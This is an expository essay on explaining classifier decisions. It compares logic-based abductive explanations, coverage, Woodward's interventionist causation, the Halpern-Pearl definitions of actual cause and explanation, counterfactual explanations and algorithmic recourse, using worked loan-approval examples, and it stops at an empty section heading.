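Cooper and Amgoud (2024) describe the problem with the one-way constraint in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. In their example, a classifier reads only one of two features, but a constraint makes the other sufficient as well. They call the explanation that cites the unread feature "superfluous", although it is "logically correct".

They solve this by comparing how many possible inputs each explanation applies to, which they call its coverage. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. With the one-way constraint, {education} covers the applicants with high education. {income} covers all of those applicants, plus those who have high incomes without high education. They therefore discard {education} and keep {income}, which is the right answer for Rule A.

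Coverage can also greatly shorten a list of explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that uses only its last feature, where a constraint sets that feature to 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. If there are 21 features, all equal to 1, then any ten of the first twenty form an abductive explanation under the constraint, which gives 184,756 explanations. Coverage removes all of them and leaves only the last feature.

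If education and income always match, however, {education} and {income} cover exactly the same applicants. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations equivalent and keep one from each group, but give no rule for choosing it. Gorji and Rubin also choose one arbitrarily. Either choice is fine for someone who only wants to know which applicants get approved. But a program that returned {education} would satisfy the definition and still give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what Rule A uses.

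Selecting explanations by coverage can even eliminate the features that a rule uses and keep one that it doesn't. Suppose the bank gives premium status to everyone with high income or high savings, and to nobody else. The loan form records premium status, but Rule B doesn't use it. For an applicant with high income and high savings, {premium} guarantees approval and covers everyone approved under Rule B. {income} and {savings} each cover fewer people, because some qualify through income alone and others through savings alone, so selecting by coverage keeps only {premium}.

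This example is adapted from Cooper and Amgoud, simplified to three features and with the roles exchanged. Their classifier would use only the premium field, and {premium} is the right explanation for it. But it gives the same output as Rule B for every possible applicant, so their definition must give the same explanation for both. Coverage finds the most general description of who gets approved, which sometimes coincides with what the model uses.

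Finding an explanation with the widest coverage takes a lot of computation. One counterexample refutes a guarantee, but to show that no other explanation has wider coverage, a solver has to rule out every alternative, and each alternative needs its own check across all possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this puts the problem in a class that complexity theorists believe to be harder than checking a guarantee.

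One proposal is to check only a sample of inputs, which is fast and works even when nobody can see inside the model. But the sample then acts as a constraint, because any combination missing from it is treated as impossible. In the proposal's example, a sample of mammals and birds could yield "it is a mammal because it feeds its young milk" and "it is not a mammal because it lays eggs", even though a platypus does both. Similarly, if the bank's records contain no one with high education and a low income, {education} becomes a reason under Rule A even if no law links education to income.

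A simpler fix is to return to the original definition and count impossible applicants too. {education} then fails under Rule A, because the rule would refuse a form with high education and a low income, even if nobody ever submits one. {premium} fails under Rule B in the same way. The original definition gets these cases right because it lets us set each field regardless of what normally goes with it, much as an intervention does.

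Requiring the guarantee to hold even for impossible inputs makes explanations longer, as the shortlisting example shows, and makes them depend on how a model treats inputs unlike any in its training data. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so a guarantee for an image network that also covers static may need a large part of the picture. But if education and income always match, Rule A and a rule that uses only education differ only on impossible forms. Anyone who wants to know which rule the bank is using therefore has to consider those forms, even though, as Gorji and Rubin could point out, nobody will ever submit one.

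## Explanation as dependence under intervention

We run a small experiment when we fill in a loan form that no real applicant could submit, to see what the rule does with it. The philosopher of science James Woodward built a theory of explanation on experiments of this kind. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) argues that to explain a fact, we have to trace what it depends on, meaning which changes would have altered it if someone had made them. The theory needs an exact account of what counts as making a change.

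### Direct causes and interventions

In Woodward's simplest test, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*. This test can miss effects that cancel out. Suppose each extra unit of income adds 6 points to a credit score but also leads people to borrow 2 more units, and each unit of debt subtracts 3 points. Raising someone's income then leaves their score unchanged, even though the formula uses income.

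For such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward defines *X* as a direct cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* changes *Y* while other interventions hold every other variable in the system fixed at some value. If we hold debt fixed at any level, an extra unit of income adds 6 points to the score, so income is a direct cause of the score.

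An intervention on *X*, made to find out whether *X* causes *Y*, has to meet four conditions:

1. The intervention alone determines *X*, so that *X* no longer responds to its usual causes.
2. The intervention does not cause *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
3. Nothing that affects *Y* by such a route causes the intervention.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through *X* to *Y*.

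A doctor who hands out a useless drug breaks the second condition if patients recover because they expect to. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down whenever she sees that the air pressure is falling breaks the third. Storms will still follow the needle's fall, although it doesn't cause them.

All four conditions mention causes, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and Woodward does not try to make them do so. This circularity does little harm in practice, because none of the conditions requires us to know already whether *X* causes *Y*. A clerk can check that she has overwritten only the income field before she finds out whether the decision changes. Judea Pearl's do(*X* = *x*) is more permissive, since it replaces an equation whether or not anything could carry out the change, while Woodward requires that the change at least make sense. This difference does not matter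 for the fields of a form, though it may for a mathematical function.

### Flagpoles, barometers and salt

If we cut the ten-metre flagpole in half, its shadow halves too. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, adds two more experiments. Replacing the sun with a light at a different angle also changes the shadow's length. Blocking sunlight from the pole with a barrier removes the shadow but changes neither the pole's height nor the sun's position. Height and angle therefore cause the shadow's length and it causes neither of them, even though any two of the three quantities entail the third.

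Woodward grants that the interventionist account will disappoint anyone puzzled about what causal direction is. An intervention already has a direction, from the person intervening to the thing changed, so the account relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. An engineer can still use it to find out which of two logged numbers produced the other, which Hempel's conditions do not make possible.

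The barometer example has to be described with probabilities. Low pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm, so P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm). If we set the needle by tossing a coin, the reading no longer depends on pressure, and P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the same as P(storm). For the same reason, the tax band does not explain Rule A's approvals.

Even complete knowledge of how quantities vary together can leave the causes open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a pair of equation systems, which we can adapt to a credit score. Suppose that

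savings = 0.5 × income + gifts

score = 3 × income + 2 × savings.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

score = 4 × income + 2 × gifts.

We could keep the savings equation and replace the old score equation with this new one. The two systems have exactly the same solutions, so they entail the same score for every applicant. But they give different results if someone intervenes to add one unit to an applicant's savings without changing income or gifts. In the original system, the score rises by 2 points. In the rewritten one, the score stays the same because savings do not appear in its equation. A derivation from either system is valid, but at most one system describes how the bank computes the score.

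Hexed salt and Rule A's education field are easy cases for the interventionist account, because intervening on the spell or the field never changes the outcome, whatever else we hold fixed.

Under Rule B, savings decide the outcome when income is low, so by Woodward's definition they are a direct cause of the rule's decisions. This is correct for the rule in general, but it gives us no grounds for rejecting the explanation "approved because her income was high and her savings were low", even though her savings had no effect on the decision. To reject it, we need a definition of what caused a particular outcome.

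### What caused this approval

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Pearl proposed such a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. The definition applies within a context, which is a setting of the exogenous variables and so fixes everything that happened. *X* can be one variable or several together. In a given context, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

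- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values for *X*, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables *W*, such that the outcome would not have occurred if *X* had taken those other values while *W* kept the values it actually had.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is the "but-for" test that lawyers use: the outcome would not have happened without the cause. AC3 removes unnecessary parts of a cause. Halpern points out that without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of a fire whenever dropping the cigarette was. AC3 also removes the low savings from our applicant's explanation, because lowering her income would have been enough to get her refused.

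Under Rule B, the applicant whose income and savings are both high would still be approved if either one alone were lowered, so by the but-for test neither caused the approval. AC2 doesn't change this result, because it lets us hold the other feature fixed only at its actual value, which is high. Only lowering both produces a refusal, so the pair is the cause, and each feature is part of it.

The 2005 definition lets us hold other variables at values they did not actually have. If we suppose that savings are low, income decides the outcome. The definition also requires that high income still secure approval both when savings are low and when they are returned to high. Income meets this requirement, so it is a cause by itself, and the same is true of savings.

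| Test | High income and high savings under Rule B |
|---|---|
| But-for test, one feature at a time | Neither is a cause |
| Modified definition (2015) | The pair is the cause, and each feature is part of it |
| 2005 definition | Each is a cause by itself |
| Woodward's direct cause, other feature held at any value | Each is a cause by itself |

Halpern works through the same case using a forest fire, where lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. The modified definition arguably has the advantage of distinguishing this fire from one that needed both. A fire that needed both is like the refusal of a loan applicant whose income and savings are both low. Raising either would have got her the loan, so each low value is by itself a cause of the refusal.

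The 2005 definition is closer to the logicians' approach. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) relates it to the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The definition and the test agree under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples. Every feature in an abductive explanation is also a necessary element of a sufficient set.

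But if we can suppose other values, we also have to count causes that nobody would accept. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, with none for a third candidate. Under the 2005 definition, the two people who voted for the loser are causes of the winner's victory. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the winner would have led that candidate 9 to 8, and if one of the two had then switched to the third candidate as well, the result would have been a tie. The modified definition excludes these two voters because the eight never switched.

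The modified definition also has a problem case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or there is no poison. Both are true, so the equation is the same as Rule B's, and the antidote is part of a cause of the survival. Under the 2005 definition, it is a cause by itself. Most people would say the antidote did nothing.

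Salmon's man who takes his wife's birth-control pills fits the same pattern if we assume, for simplicity, that everyone becomes pregnant except men and people who take the pills. Woodward could reply that effects are relative to background circumstances, and that among men, changing who takes the pills doesn't affect who becomes pregnant. That is right about the pills, but among applicants with high savings, changing income doesn't affect Rule B's decision either, so the same reply would rule out the high income as an explanation.

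A test that uses only the equations cannot accept the income and reject the pills. Halpern concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". The proposed addition ranks situations by how normal they are and lets us ignore supposed situations that are not at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee without an antidote fails this requirement. An applicant with low income and low savings presumably passes, since banks see such applicants every day. This gives sensible answers, but the ranking has to come from outside the classifier, because the classifier's weights do not contain one.

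### Halpern's definition of an explanation

An actual cause belongs to one context. An explanation, as Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, present Halpern's definition, has to hold up across a whole set of contexts *K*, the situations under consideration. *X* = *x* explains an outcome relative to *K* if:

- **EX1a.** In every context in *K* where *X* = *x* and the outcome both occur, at least one member of *X* is an actual cause or part of one.
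- **EX1b.** In every context in *K*, intervening to set *X* to *x* produces the outcome.
- **EX2.** No smaller part of *X* meets these two conditions.
- **EX3.** *X* = *x* and the outcome occur together in at least one context in *K*.

EX1b is much like the logicians' guarantee, except that it concerns features set by intervention. EX1a adds the causal requirement. For Rule B, let *K* contain all four combinations of income and savings. Setting income to high produces approval in all four. High income is a cause by itself where savings are low, and part of the pair that is the cause where savings are high. So high income explains the approval, and by the same reasoning, so do high savings. The pair is the actual cause when both are high, but it is not an explanation, because either one alone is enough.

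Mothilal and colleagues, who applied the definition to machine learning in 2021, used a stricter version that requires the explanation itself to contain a whole cause in every context. Chockler and Halpern object with the example of an election in which three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. If all three vote for the candidate, the stricter version accepts only the three votes together as an explanation of the victory, but Chockler and Halpern think citing any one voter should be enough. Under Rule B, the stricter version would leave only the pair as an explanation. A firm believer in the dependence thesis might prefer that, because the pair is what would have to change for the applicant to lose the loan.

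Few sets of pixels guarantee a label in every context, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, which have two scores. The first is the proportion of contexts that satisfy EX1a, among those where *X* = *x* and the outcome occurs. The second is the probability that setting *X* to *x* produces the outcome.

The choice of contexts matters a great deal. Fewer than 1% of people ever develop a brain tumour. If the contexts are scans from the general population, a single pixel can score very well as an explanation of "no tumour". Nearly every scan with that pixel value has no tumour, and changing the pixel along with some others would typically produce the label "tumour". Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but would count only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and would require both scores to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels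 from all the most likely tumour sites.

### The equivalence with abductive explanations

High income alone and high savings alone are also the two abductive explanations of this approval. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) treat a classifier as a two-level causal model in which the context sets each input feature directly, the features determine the output, and no feature affects another. They prove that if *K* contains every possible input, a set of features is a causal explanation exactly when it is an abductive one.

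Most of the proof is showing that "setting these features produces class *c* in every context" means the same as "every input with these feature values gets class *c*". They are equivalent because, in a two-level model, intervening on some features leaves the others unchanged, and across all contexts those others take every combination of values. Both definitions also require the set of features to be minimal.

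The remaining requirement, EX1a, is that some member of the set be part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern had already shown that it always holds under these conditions. The classifier sometimes gives another class, so changing some of the features can alter the output. A minimal set of features that can alter the output in this way is a contrastive explanation. It is also an actual cause, because changing only some of those features would not alter the output. Every set that guarantees the class shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, so every such set contains part of an actual cause.

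Kelly and Chockler prove that contrastive explanations and actual causes always coincide in this setting. For the applicant with high income and high savings, the contrastive explanation and the actual cause are both the combination of high income and high savings.

Nobody can try every possible image, so researchers hide parts of the one they have. In Kelly and Chockler's model, each pixel is either visible or masked (replaced by a preset value). Under the simplest definition, an explanation is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the original class when all the others are masked. This definition considers only one context. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defends that restriction, arguing that requiring a set of contexts gives much less intuitive results for images.

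The answer then depends on what the mask puts in place of the hidden pixels. Suppose we explain Rule B's approval by hiding fields. If we replace hidden fields with "low", an application with every field hidden is refused, and revealing the high income gets it approved, so the explanation is {income}. If we replace them with "high", the application is approved even with every field hidden, so the explanation is the empty set. The rule and the applicant are the same in both cases. Kelly and Chockler allow for this by letting the masking value vary from pixel to pixel, so a researcher can, for instance, lay the chosen pixels over a different photograph.

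Testing a set of pixels with one mask also doesn't show whether the set would still be enough for the label if less of the photograph were hidden. Kelly and Chockler found a case where it isn't, using ResNet50, a widely used image network. ResNet50 labels one photograph "ladybug", and it gives the same label when all but a small set of the pixels are masked. Unmasking just a few more pixels changes the label to "adolescent newt", and unmasking the rest changes it back to "ladybug". The small set is not an abductive explanation, because it is sufficient in one context and not in another.

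This limits what we can conclude from the speed of their software. Kelly and Chockler report about six seconds per image on ResNet50, and say that causal explanations have the same formal properties as the logicians' explanations but take less computation. But the equivalence covers explanations checked against every possible input, and they prove that finding any of their explanations exactly is intractable. The software instead ranks the pixels by estimated influence, adds them in that order and sets all the masked ones to zero.

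Its sufficient sets averaged about 2,170 pixels, or 4% of an image. In one photograph of a washbasin, the network labeled the sufficient pixels correctly with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. Sets this small would probably fail a solver's test on most images. They come from real interventions and are useful evidence about what the network responds to, but they do not come with a guarantee.

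### When the two accounts give different answers

The accounts agree when the inputs are the output's only direct causes, we can set each input without affecting the others, every combination of inputs can occur, and the output varies. A form that a clerk types into a simple classifier meets these conditions. The table shows what happens to our applicant with high income and high savings when we keep Rule B but change how its variables are connected.

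| Connections | Minimal guarantees | Actual cause | Halpern's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings are independent, and the rule reads both | {income} and {savings} | {income, savings} | {income} and {savings} |
| Income determines savings, and the rule reads both | {income} and {savings} | {income} | {income} |
| The program looks at savings only if income is low | {income} and {savings} | {income} | {income} |

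The second row adapts an example from Chockler and Halpern. Suppose people with high incomes always build up high savings and nobody else does. Lowering the applicant's income would lower her savings too, and she would be refused. Lowering only her savings would leave her income high, and she would be approved. Income is therefore a cause by itself, and AC3 rules out adding savings to it. Yet high savings guarantee approval, even when we set them by intervention. This case concerns the world in which applicants earn and save. If we ask only about the form, where the clerk can change either field, the first row applies.

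Pixels can also depend on one another. Chockler and Halpern think good explanations of image classifiers will have to take these dependencies into account, and they knew of no method that did so when they wrote.

The third row has the structure of a well-known puzzle in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw is still the cause. Halpern gets this answer by including a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, and AC2 lets us hold that fact fixed. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy had not thrown.

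Our program works similarly. It found a high income and never reached the savings check. If we hold fixed that the savings check did not approve her, lowering her income gets her refused. No similar intervention on her savings gets her refused. The program gives the same decision as Rule B on every form, so a table of its inputs and outputs would not reveal the difference.

Verdicts like this depend on which intermediate variables we include. Halpern shows that if the model has a variable for each of three mechanisms that could produce the forest fire (lightning only, match only, or both), then the lightning and the match are each a cause, not just parts of one. Halpern considers this a feature, because including the mechanisms suggests that we care how the fire came about. Software leaves less room to choose the causes by choosing the variables, since a program either has a step on the way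 to its output or doesn't, and a log entry that no later step uses would not change the verdict. For a trained network, we have to intervene on internal components to find out what the steps are.

An explanation that cites only the actual cause can omit what a loan applicant most needs to know. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a system that rejects an applicant because his employment contract is too short, but would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity. If the system checks the contract first, the short contract is the actual cause and his ethnicity is not part of it. A complete list of minimal guarantees would include his ethnicity and expose the discrimination. McDonnell would get the same result by asking why the system rejected him rather than accepting him. A longer contract alone would not have got him accepted, so the answer has to cite both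 the contract and his ethnicity.

Even in a very simple model, one value can entail another without causing it. Halpern notes that a model that assigns *X* the value *U* + *Y* does not necessarily assign *Y* the value *X* − *U*. A structural equation can be solved for any of its variables, but it describes how only one of them gets its value. The bank, for example, works out its interest rate from the credit score. If we label the rate as the input and the score as the output, a rate of 4% guarantees a score of 18, and so is an abductive explanation of it. But if an applicant has a score of 12, which would normally mean a rate of 6%, and a manager overrides the rate and gives her 4%, her score is still 12.

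## Counterfactual explanations and whether they name causes

A bank can tell a refused applicant something about what its decision depended on, without revealing how its system works, by describing a slightly different application that would have succeeded. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. However, an explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another.

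### Finding the nearest input that changes the decision

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Given an applicant's input **x** and a desired output *y′*, they look for the alternative input **x′** that minimises

λ(*f*(**x′**) − *y′*)² + *d*(**x**, **x′**)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the two inputs. λ sets the weight of the first term. The program finds the best **x′** for one value of λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. Because this search can get stuck, the program repeats it from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

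To measure distance, they add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature varies among people in the data:

*d*(**x**, **x′**) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the median distance of people's values from the median value. This measure favours changing only a few features, which keeps explanations short.

In Beckers' example, a loan system approves a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. She would have got the loan with an income just over 100,000 or savings just over 30,000. If the median absolute deviation is 20,000 for income and 5,000 for savings, the income change has a distance of 1.25 and the savings change a distance of 1, so the explanation cites her savings, the smaller change. If other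 customers' savings varied half as much, the savings change would have a distance of 2 and the explanation would cite her income. The bank's explanation therefore depends partly on other people's savings, which its approval rule ignores.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed impossible values, including a grade average of −1.6. The weighted distance gave more sensible answers once they also restricted race to the two values in the data. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

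This shows that the network used the student's race. Explanations from the same network for white students mentioned only their exam scores. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual that leaves a protected feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

### Counterfactuals that are not causal

A counterfactual can be true without identifying a cause. If a diamond's atoms were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. If you had not written "a", you would not have written "party", but writing the letter is part of writing the word. Similarly, an applicant with a lower annual salary would have had a lower monthly salary, as a matter of arithmetic.

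The philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, excluded such cases by requiring the cause and the effect to be distinct events. Filling in a loan form and receiving a decision seem to meet this requirement. Lewis held that "if *A* had happened, *B* would have happened" is true if *B* happens in all the closest possible worlds where *A* does. Closeness depends on how well a world matches ours in its laws of nature and in particular facts.

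These two kinds of match can conflict. Suppose a barometer's needle had not fallen before a storm. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) points out that in a deterministic world, either the laws must have failed or the earlier conditions must have been different. Lewis chose the first option, imagining a "small miracle" that holds the needle up while the air pressure falls as before, so the storm still comes. Pearl's interventions give the same answer.

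Intervening on a variable affects only its descendants, meaning the variables that depend on it directly or indirectly, so earlier conditions stay the same. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that models based on closest worlds allow earlier conditions to change. In Lewis's theory, the direction from cause to effect therefore has to come from the way he ranks worlds, whereas in a causal model it comes from the equations.

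Wachter and colleagues compare their method to Pearl's because it changes the listed features and holds all the others constant. But they also look for the smallest change that alters the output, which is closer to Lewis's approach. Woodward's test for causation requires only that some change to a feature alters the output, however large the change is.

### Reasoning from a changed effect to a changed cause

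A counterfactual that keeps the laws and changes the earlier conditions is called a backtracking counterfactual. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with three variables, which we can rename to describe a loan application:

savings = income + gifts

score = income + savings + adjustment

An applicant has an income of 1, gifts of 1 and an adjustment of −1, so her savings are 2 and her score is 2. What would have happened if her savings had been 3?

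| How savings become 3 | Income | Gifts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on savings | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking to larger gifts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Backtracking to a higher income | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Backtracking to some of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The intervention has one answer. Backtracking has infinitely many, unless we add a rule for choosing which earlier conditions to change.

"Had the loan been approved, her income would have been higher" is a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from the decision back to what led to it. It is true of anyone Rule A refuses, if we hold the rule fixed. If we intervene on the decision instead, it is false, because a manager who overrides a refusal does not raise the applicant's income. Under Rule B, we can say only that a refused applicant, if approved, would have had high income or high savings.

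Backtracking counterfactuals can also include features that the model never uses. If high incomes and the higher tax band always go together, an applicant whom Rule A refused would have been in that band if the rule had approved her, even though the rule doesn't use tax bands. Backtracking counterfactuals therefore have much the same problem as deductions.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not intend backtracking counterfactuals to replace interventional ones. They quote Woodward's view that backtracking is useful for diagnosis, while questions about what causes what need interventional counterfactuals. They also cite psychological experiments in which people switched between the two kinds depending on context, so an applicant might not interpret an explanation as the bank intended.

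Wachter and colleagues' search produces results that we can state as claims about interventions, although the search itself looks like backtracking. It keeps the model's weights, starts from a desired output and works back to an input, and they describe the result as how the world "would have to be different". We can also say that if a clerk had entered £45,000 and left the other fields alone, the model would have approved the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check this by submitting the changed form.

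Tull and colleagues object that such a claim is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense if we have only the model. To know whether someone's income could change while her other features stayed the same, we need to know how those features influence one another in the world. This is true of the applicant, but on the application form a clerk can change the income field and leave the others as they are. Tull and colleagues themselves count giving a model a chosen input as an intervention.

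### Genuine causes, but not all of them

Philosophers have a test, called causal certification, for whether a method of explanation reliably identifies causes. Basic certification guarantees that the causes it cites are genuine, and complete certification guarantees that it omits none. The argument that nearest-input counterfactuals pass the basic test and fail the complete one goes as follows:

1. Someone understands why an output occurred only if they correctly believe that a particular thing caused it.
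2. An explanation meant to provide understanding must therefore give true information about causes, and it is not enough that people find it satisfying.
3. A feature, or a group of features, is a cause of a model's output if some intervention on it changes the output while the other features keep their actual values.
4. Every nearest-input counterfactual identifies at least one such feature or group.
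5. The search for the nearest input can miss others.

The first premise is close to the dependence thesis, so a supporter of the entailment thesis would reject it. The argument is more useful to people who already want explanations to name causes and need to know whether counterfactual explanations do.

The fourth premise is obvious when the counterfactual changes a single feature. But many counterfactuals change several features, sometimes more than 20, and perhaps no single change would alter the output. In this argument, a group of features therefore counts as one variable. If a bank would have approved an applicant whose income and marital status were both different, but not if only one of them were, then the pair is a cause and each feature is part of it. Since every counterfactual changes a group of one or more features, every counterfactual identifies a cause.

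This works only if the group contains nothing unnecessary. Under Rule A, raising a refused applicant's income and education together gets her approved, so without a minimality condition her education would count as part of a cause. The nearest input can't include an unnecessary change, because undoing that change would produce a nearer one, but real software does not always find the nearest input.

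Ignatiev and colleagues ran an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method on ensembles of boosted trees. The inputs it returned differed from the originals in about 21 features on average. In 99% of cases, at least one changed feature could have kept its original value without undoing the new decision, and in those cases about half of the changes were unnecessary on average. DiCE, another popular program, made at least one unnecessary change in 23% of cases. An applicant who treats every changed feature as a cause would therefore often be wrong, even though the changes include a genuine cause.

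The fifth premise matters most to someone contesting a decision. Suppose a model refuses Alex a loan and he suspects that his race was a cause. Changing either his income or his race would reverse the decision, but the explanation mentions only income because that change is smaller. A dishonest bank could ensure this by choosing a distance measure that counts any change of race as very large. Well-meaning developers can produce the same result by excluding changes that people cannot make. Race could also be part of a cause if changing it would alter the decision only together with a change in income.

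Alex can conclude that race played no part only if he knows that the list of causes is complete. The proposed remedy is to give people two lists. To make the first, a program tests every feature and every group of features, and records each one that can change the output. The list might show that one feature was a cause by itself, that two others were parts of a second cause, and that there were no other causes. It could be very long, so applicants would search it as a database.

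The second list contains ordinary counterfactuals, chosen because people can act on them. The first list would be poor advice, since an applicant might learn from it that she would have got the loan if she were six years younger or had no debt.

A model with *d* features has 2^*d* − 1 groups, so testing them all takes a lot of computation, and the proposal leaves open whether this is feasible. If we keep only the minimal groups, the complete list is the set of all contrastive explanations, and logicians already have programs that enumerate these for many kinds of model. Alex may not need the whole list, because he can settle his suspicion by finding out whether any minimal group includes race.

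### Guaranteeing the new decision over a whole region

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that one changed input gets a different output. If something else in the application changes too, the new decision may not hold. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which specifies the features to change, their new values and the features to keep as they are. It guarantees the new output whatever values the remaining features take.

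Their example has three features, and the output is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 or if *x*₃ is 1. We can read this as a bank that approves anyone who has high income and high savings, or who has a guarantor. It refuses an applicant with high income, low savings and no guarantor. Two changes to a single feature would reverse the decision, so on a closest-worlds account she would have got the loan if she had had high savings or a guarantor. The conjunctive explanations say more about each option:

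- If her savings become high and her income stays high, the bank approves her with or without a guarantor.
- If she gets a guarantor, the bank approves her whatever her income and savings are.

An ordinary counterfactual would suggest raising her savings without warning her that this works only while her income stays high.

To find such an explanation, a program first finds a contrastive explanation and a changed input that produces the new output. It then finds an abductive explanation of the new output that includes all the changed features. The other features in this abductive explanation are the ones to keep. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that such an abductive explanation always exists. They also prove that the minimal sets of features to change are the same as in contrastive explanations, so the method identifies the same causes and adds the conditions under which changing them works.

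They tested it on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks. It finished every time, in about two seconds on average for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The explanations changed about two features on average. By comparison, listing all the closest inputs with a different output took more than five minutes for 428 of the tree-ensemble predictions, and one prediction had 17,697 such inputs.

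The guarantees were much broader for the tree ensembles, where on average 58% of features could take any value. For the networks, the average was only 22%, even after an extra step to broaden the guarantee, and in 12% of cases the guarantee covered only a single input. These networks had at most 1,121 weights, so we can't infer much about large networks from these results.

### When a counterfactual becomes advice

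Even this guarantee assumes that an applicant can change some features without changing others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that when she cannot, the nearest counterfactual can be poor advice on recourse, which means getting an unfavourable decision reversed by changing one's situation.

Their main example is the applicant with an income of 75,000, who needs just over 100,000 if her savings stay the same. But if she saves 30% of her income, a 10,000 rise in income also raises her savings by 3,000. This adds 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000 to her total, so an income just over 85,000 is enough.

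Beckers distinguishes three ways to interpret an explanation that cites her income:

| What happens to the other features | Income she needs |
|---|---|
| All stay at their actual values, including savings of 25,000 | just over 100,000 |
| Nobody intervenes on them, so savings rise with income | just over 85,000 |
| Some named features stay at their actual values, and the rest respond to the change | depends on which are named |

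Wachter and colleagues use the first interpretation. The second requires a smaller change from the applicant, but Beckers points out that it could mislead her into thinking her savings no longer matter. If she spends some of them, the bank will refuse her again. He proposes also telling people which features they must leave alone. Here, the applicant would learn that 85,000 is enough if her initial deposit stays at 2,500 and she lets her savings grow as before. Beckers proves that all three interpretations agree if no feature influences another.

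Advice from a counterfactual can also fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team whose model recommends moving a rice paddy to higher ground. If every 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move may not improve the predicted harvest. An applicant who finds a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment, which a bank might count against her. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features a counterfactual lists is guaranteed to work only if those features do not influence any others.

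"Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proposes searching for the interventions that take the least effort and lead to the desired decision once all their effects are included. The method was tested on German credit data, where a model had classed one 32-year-old man as a risky borrower. The nearest counterfactual would have had him wait six years. The proposed method suggested that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, actions based on nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the proposed method's for one kind of model and 65% more for another.

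Their method was bound to do at least as well, because it minimises the same cost they used to compare the results. The size of its advantage depends on their causal model, which they built by assuming which features influence which and fitting linear equations to the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the advice could fail too.

Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the existing explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", since they ignore how features influence one another. Wachter and colleagues had acknowledged that these explanations treat features as independent. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that independence is a sensible assumption for an applicant checking whether the bank has the right data about her. Correcting a mistyped income doesn't change the savings on the form, so the applicant's corrected income would have to be over 100,000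 to change the decision.

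## Whether a mathematical function can have causes

On causal accounts of explanation, a loan application can cause a decision. Some philosophers object that a trained model is a mathematical function, and that nothing in mathematics causes anything. For example, the number 4 does not cause its square to be 16. If they are right, a model's output never causally depends on its input, so no explanation of a model can satisfy the dependence thesis.

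### The function, the program and the machine

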